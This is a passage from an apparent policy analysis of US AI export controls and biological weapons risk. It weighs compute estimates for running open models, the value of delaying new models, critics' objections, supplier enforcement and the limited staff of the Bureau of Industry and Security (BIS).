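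Using a finished model takes far less computing still. At one byte per parameter, about 20 Nvidia H200 chips could hold Kimi K3's weights in memory, and even a comfortable set-up of 32 would use only about 4% of the rule's limit. If the model used every parameter for every word fragment, writing 10,000 answers of 2,000 fragments each would take about 10^20 operations, roughly a millionth of a 10^26-operation training run. A weapons programme in an embargoed country could do all of this on rented chips without anyone needing a licence under the new rule. A licence would be required only if the supplier knew about the weapons work and the older catch-alls applied.

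The rule is therefore nearly useless against misuse of models that already exist. Its value in reducing weapons risk depends on whether it delays new ones. If Moonshot and Z.ai can't rent enough chips, their next open models may arrive later or be less capable, and everyone who depends on those models will have to wait too. But developers learn to train with fewer chips and can copy abilities from American models by distillation, so the delay could be short.

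Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control, and that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the agencies policing it. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on access to deployed models. For weapons risks, limiting access is a better fit than limiting training compute because it applies when someone asks a model a dangerous question.

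### Is delay worth the burden?

Critics of export controls say the rules mainly burden people who obey them, because careful companies pay for lawyers and lose time while someone planning to poison a city will ignore the rules. Just Security made this argument about controls on open models, which it said would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues think the rules can even increase biological risk by getting in the way of safety testing.

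Critics are right that export penalties won't deter a lone attacker, since a person willing to risk life in prison for using a biological weapon won't be put off by a BIS fine. But enforcement does work on suppliers. Cadence was a profitable public company, and the cloud firms that might host a dangerous model have just as much to lose. Most attackers need help from somebody, so cautious suppliers can stop an attack even if the attacker never thinks about export law.

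Delay is also useful, but only if governments act during it. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If chip controls held back an open model with Mythos 5.1's biological abilities from spring 2027 until the following winter, it would arrive after federally funded American researchers had to start buying DNA from approved suppliers. The delay would be much more useful if Congress also extended screening to everyone else in that time.

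A ban on American open models is unlikely to cause the same delay. A more recent Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models. That objection is hard to answer for general chatbots as long as Chinese companies release comparable models within months. It is weaker for a specialised biological model with no foreign equivalent, because keeping the weights private might delay misuse by years.

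BIS had fewer than 600 people in 2024, so it can't examine every answer a model gives or every laboratory's shared drive. It could do more by concentrating on the few companies that host the most capable models and on private models trained on dangerous data. To do that well, it would need some staff who understand biology and can judge whether a provider's filters work, or regular help from the testers at CAISI, which is in the same department.
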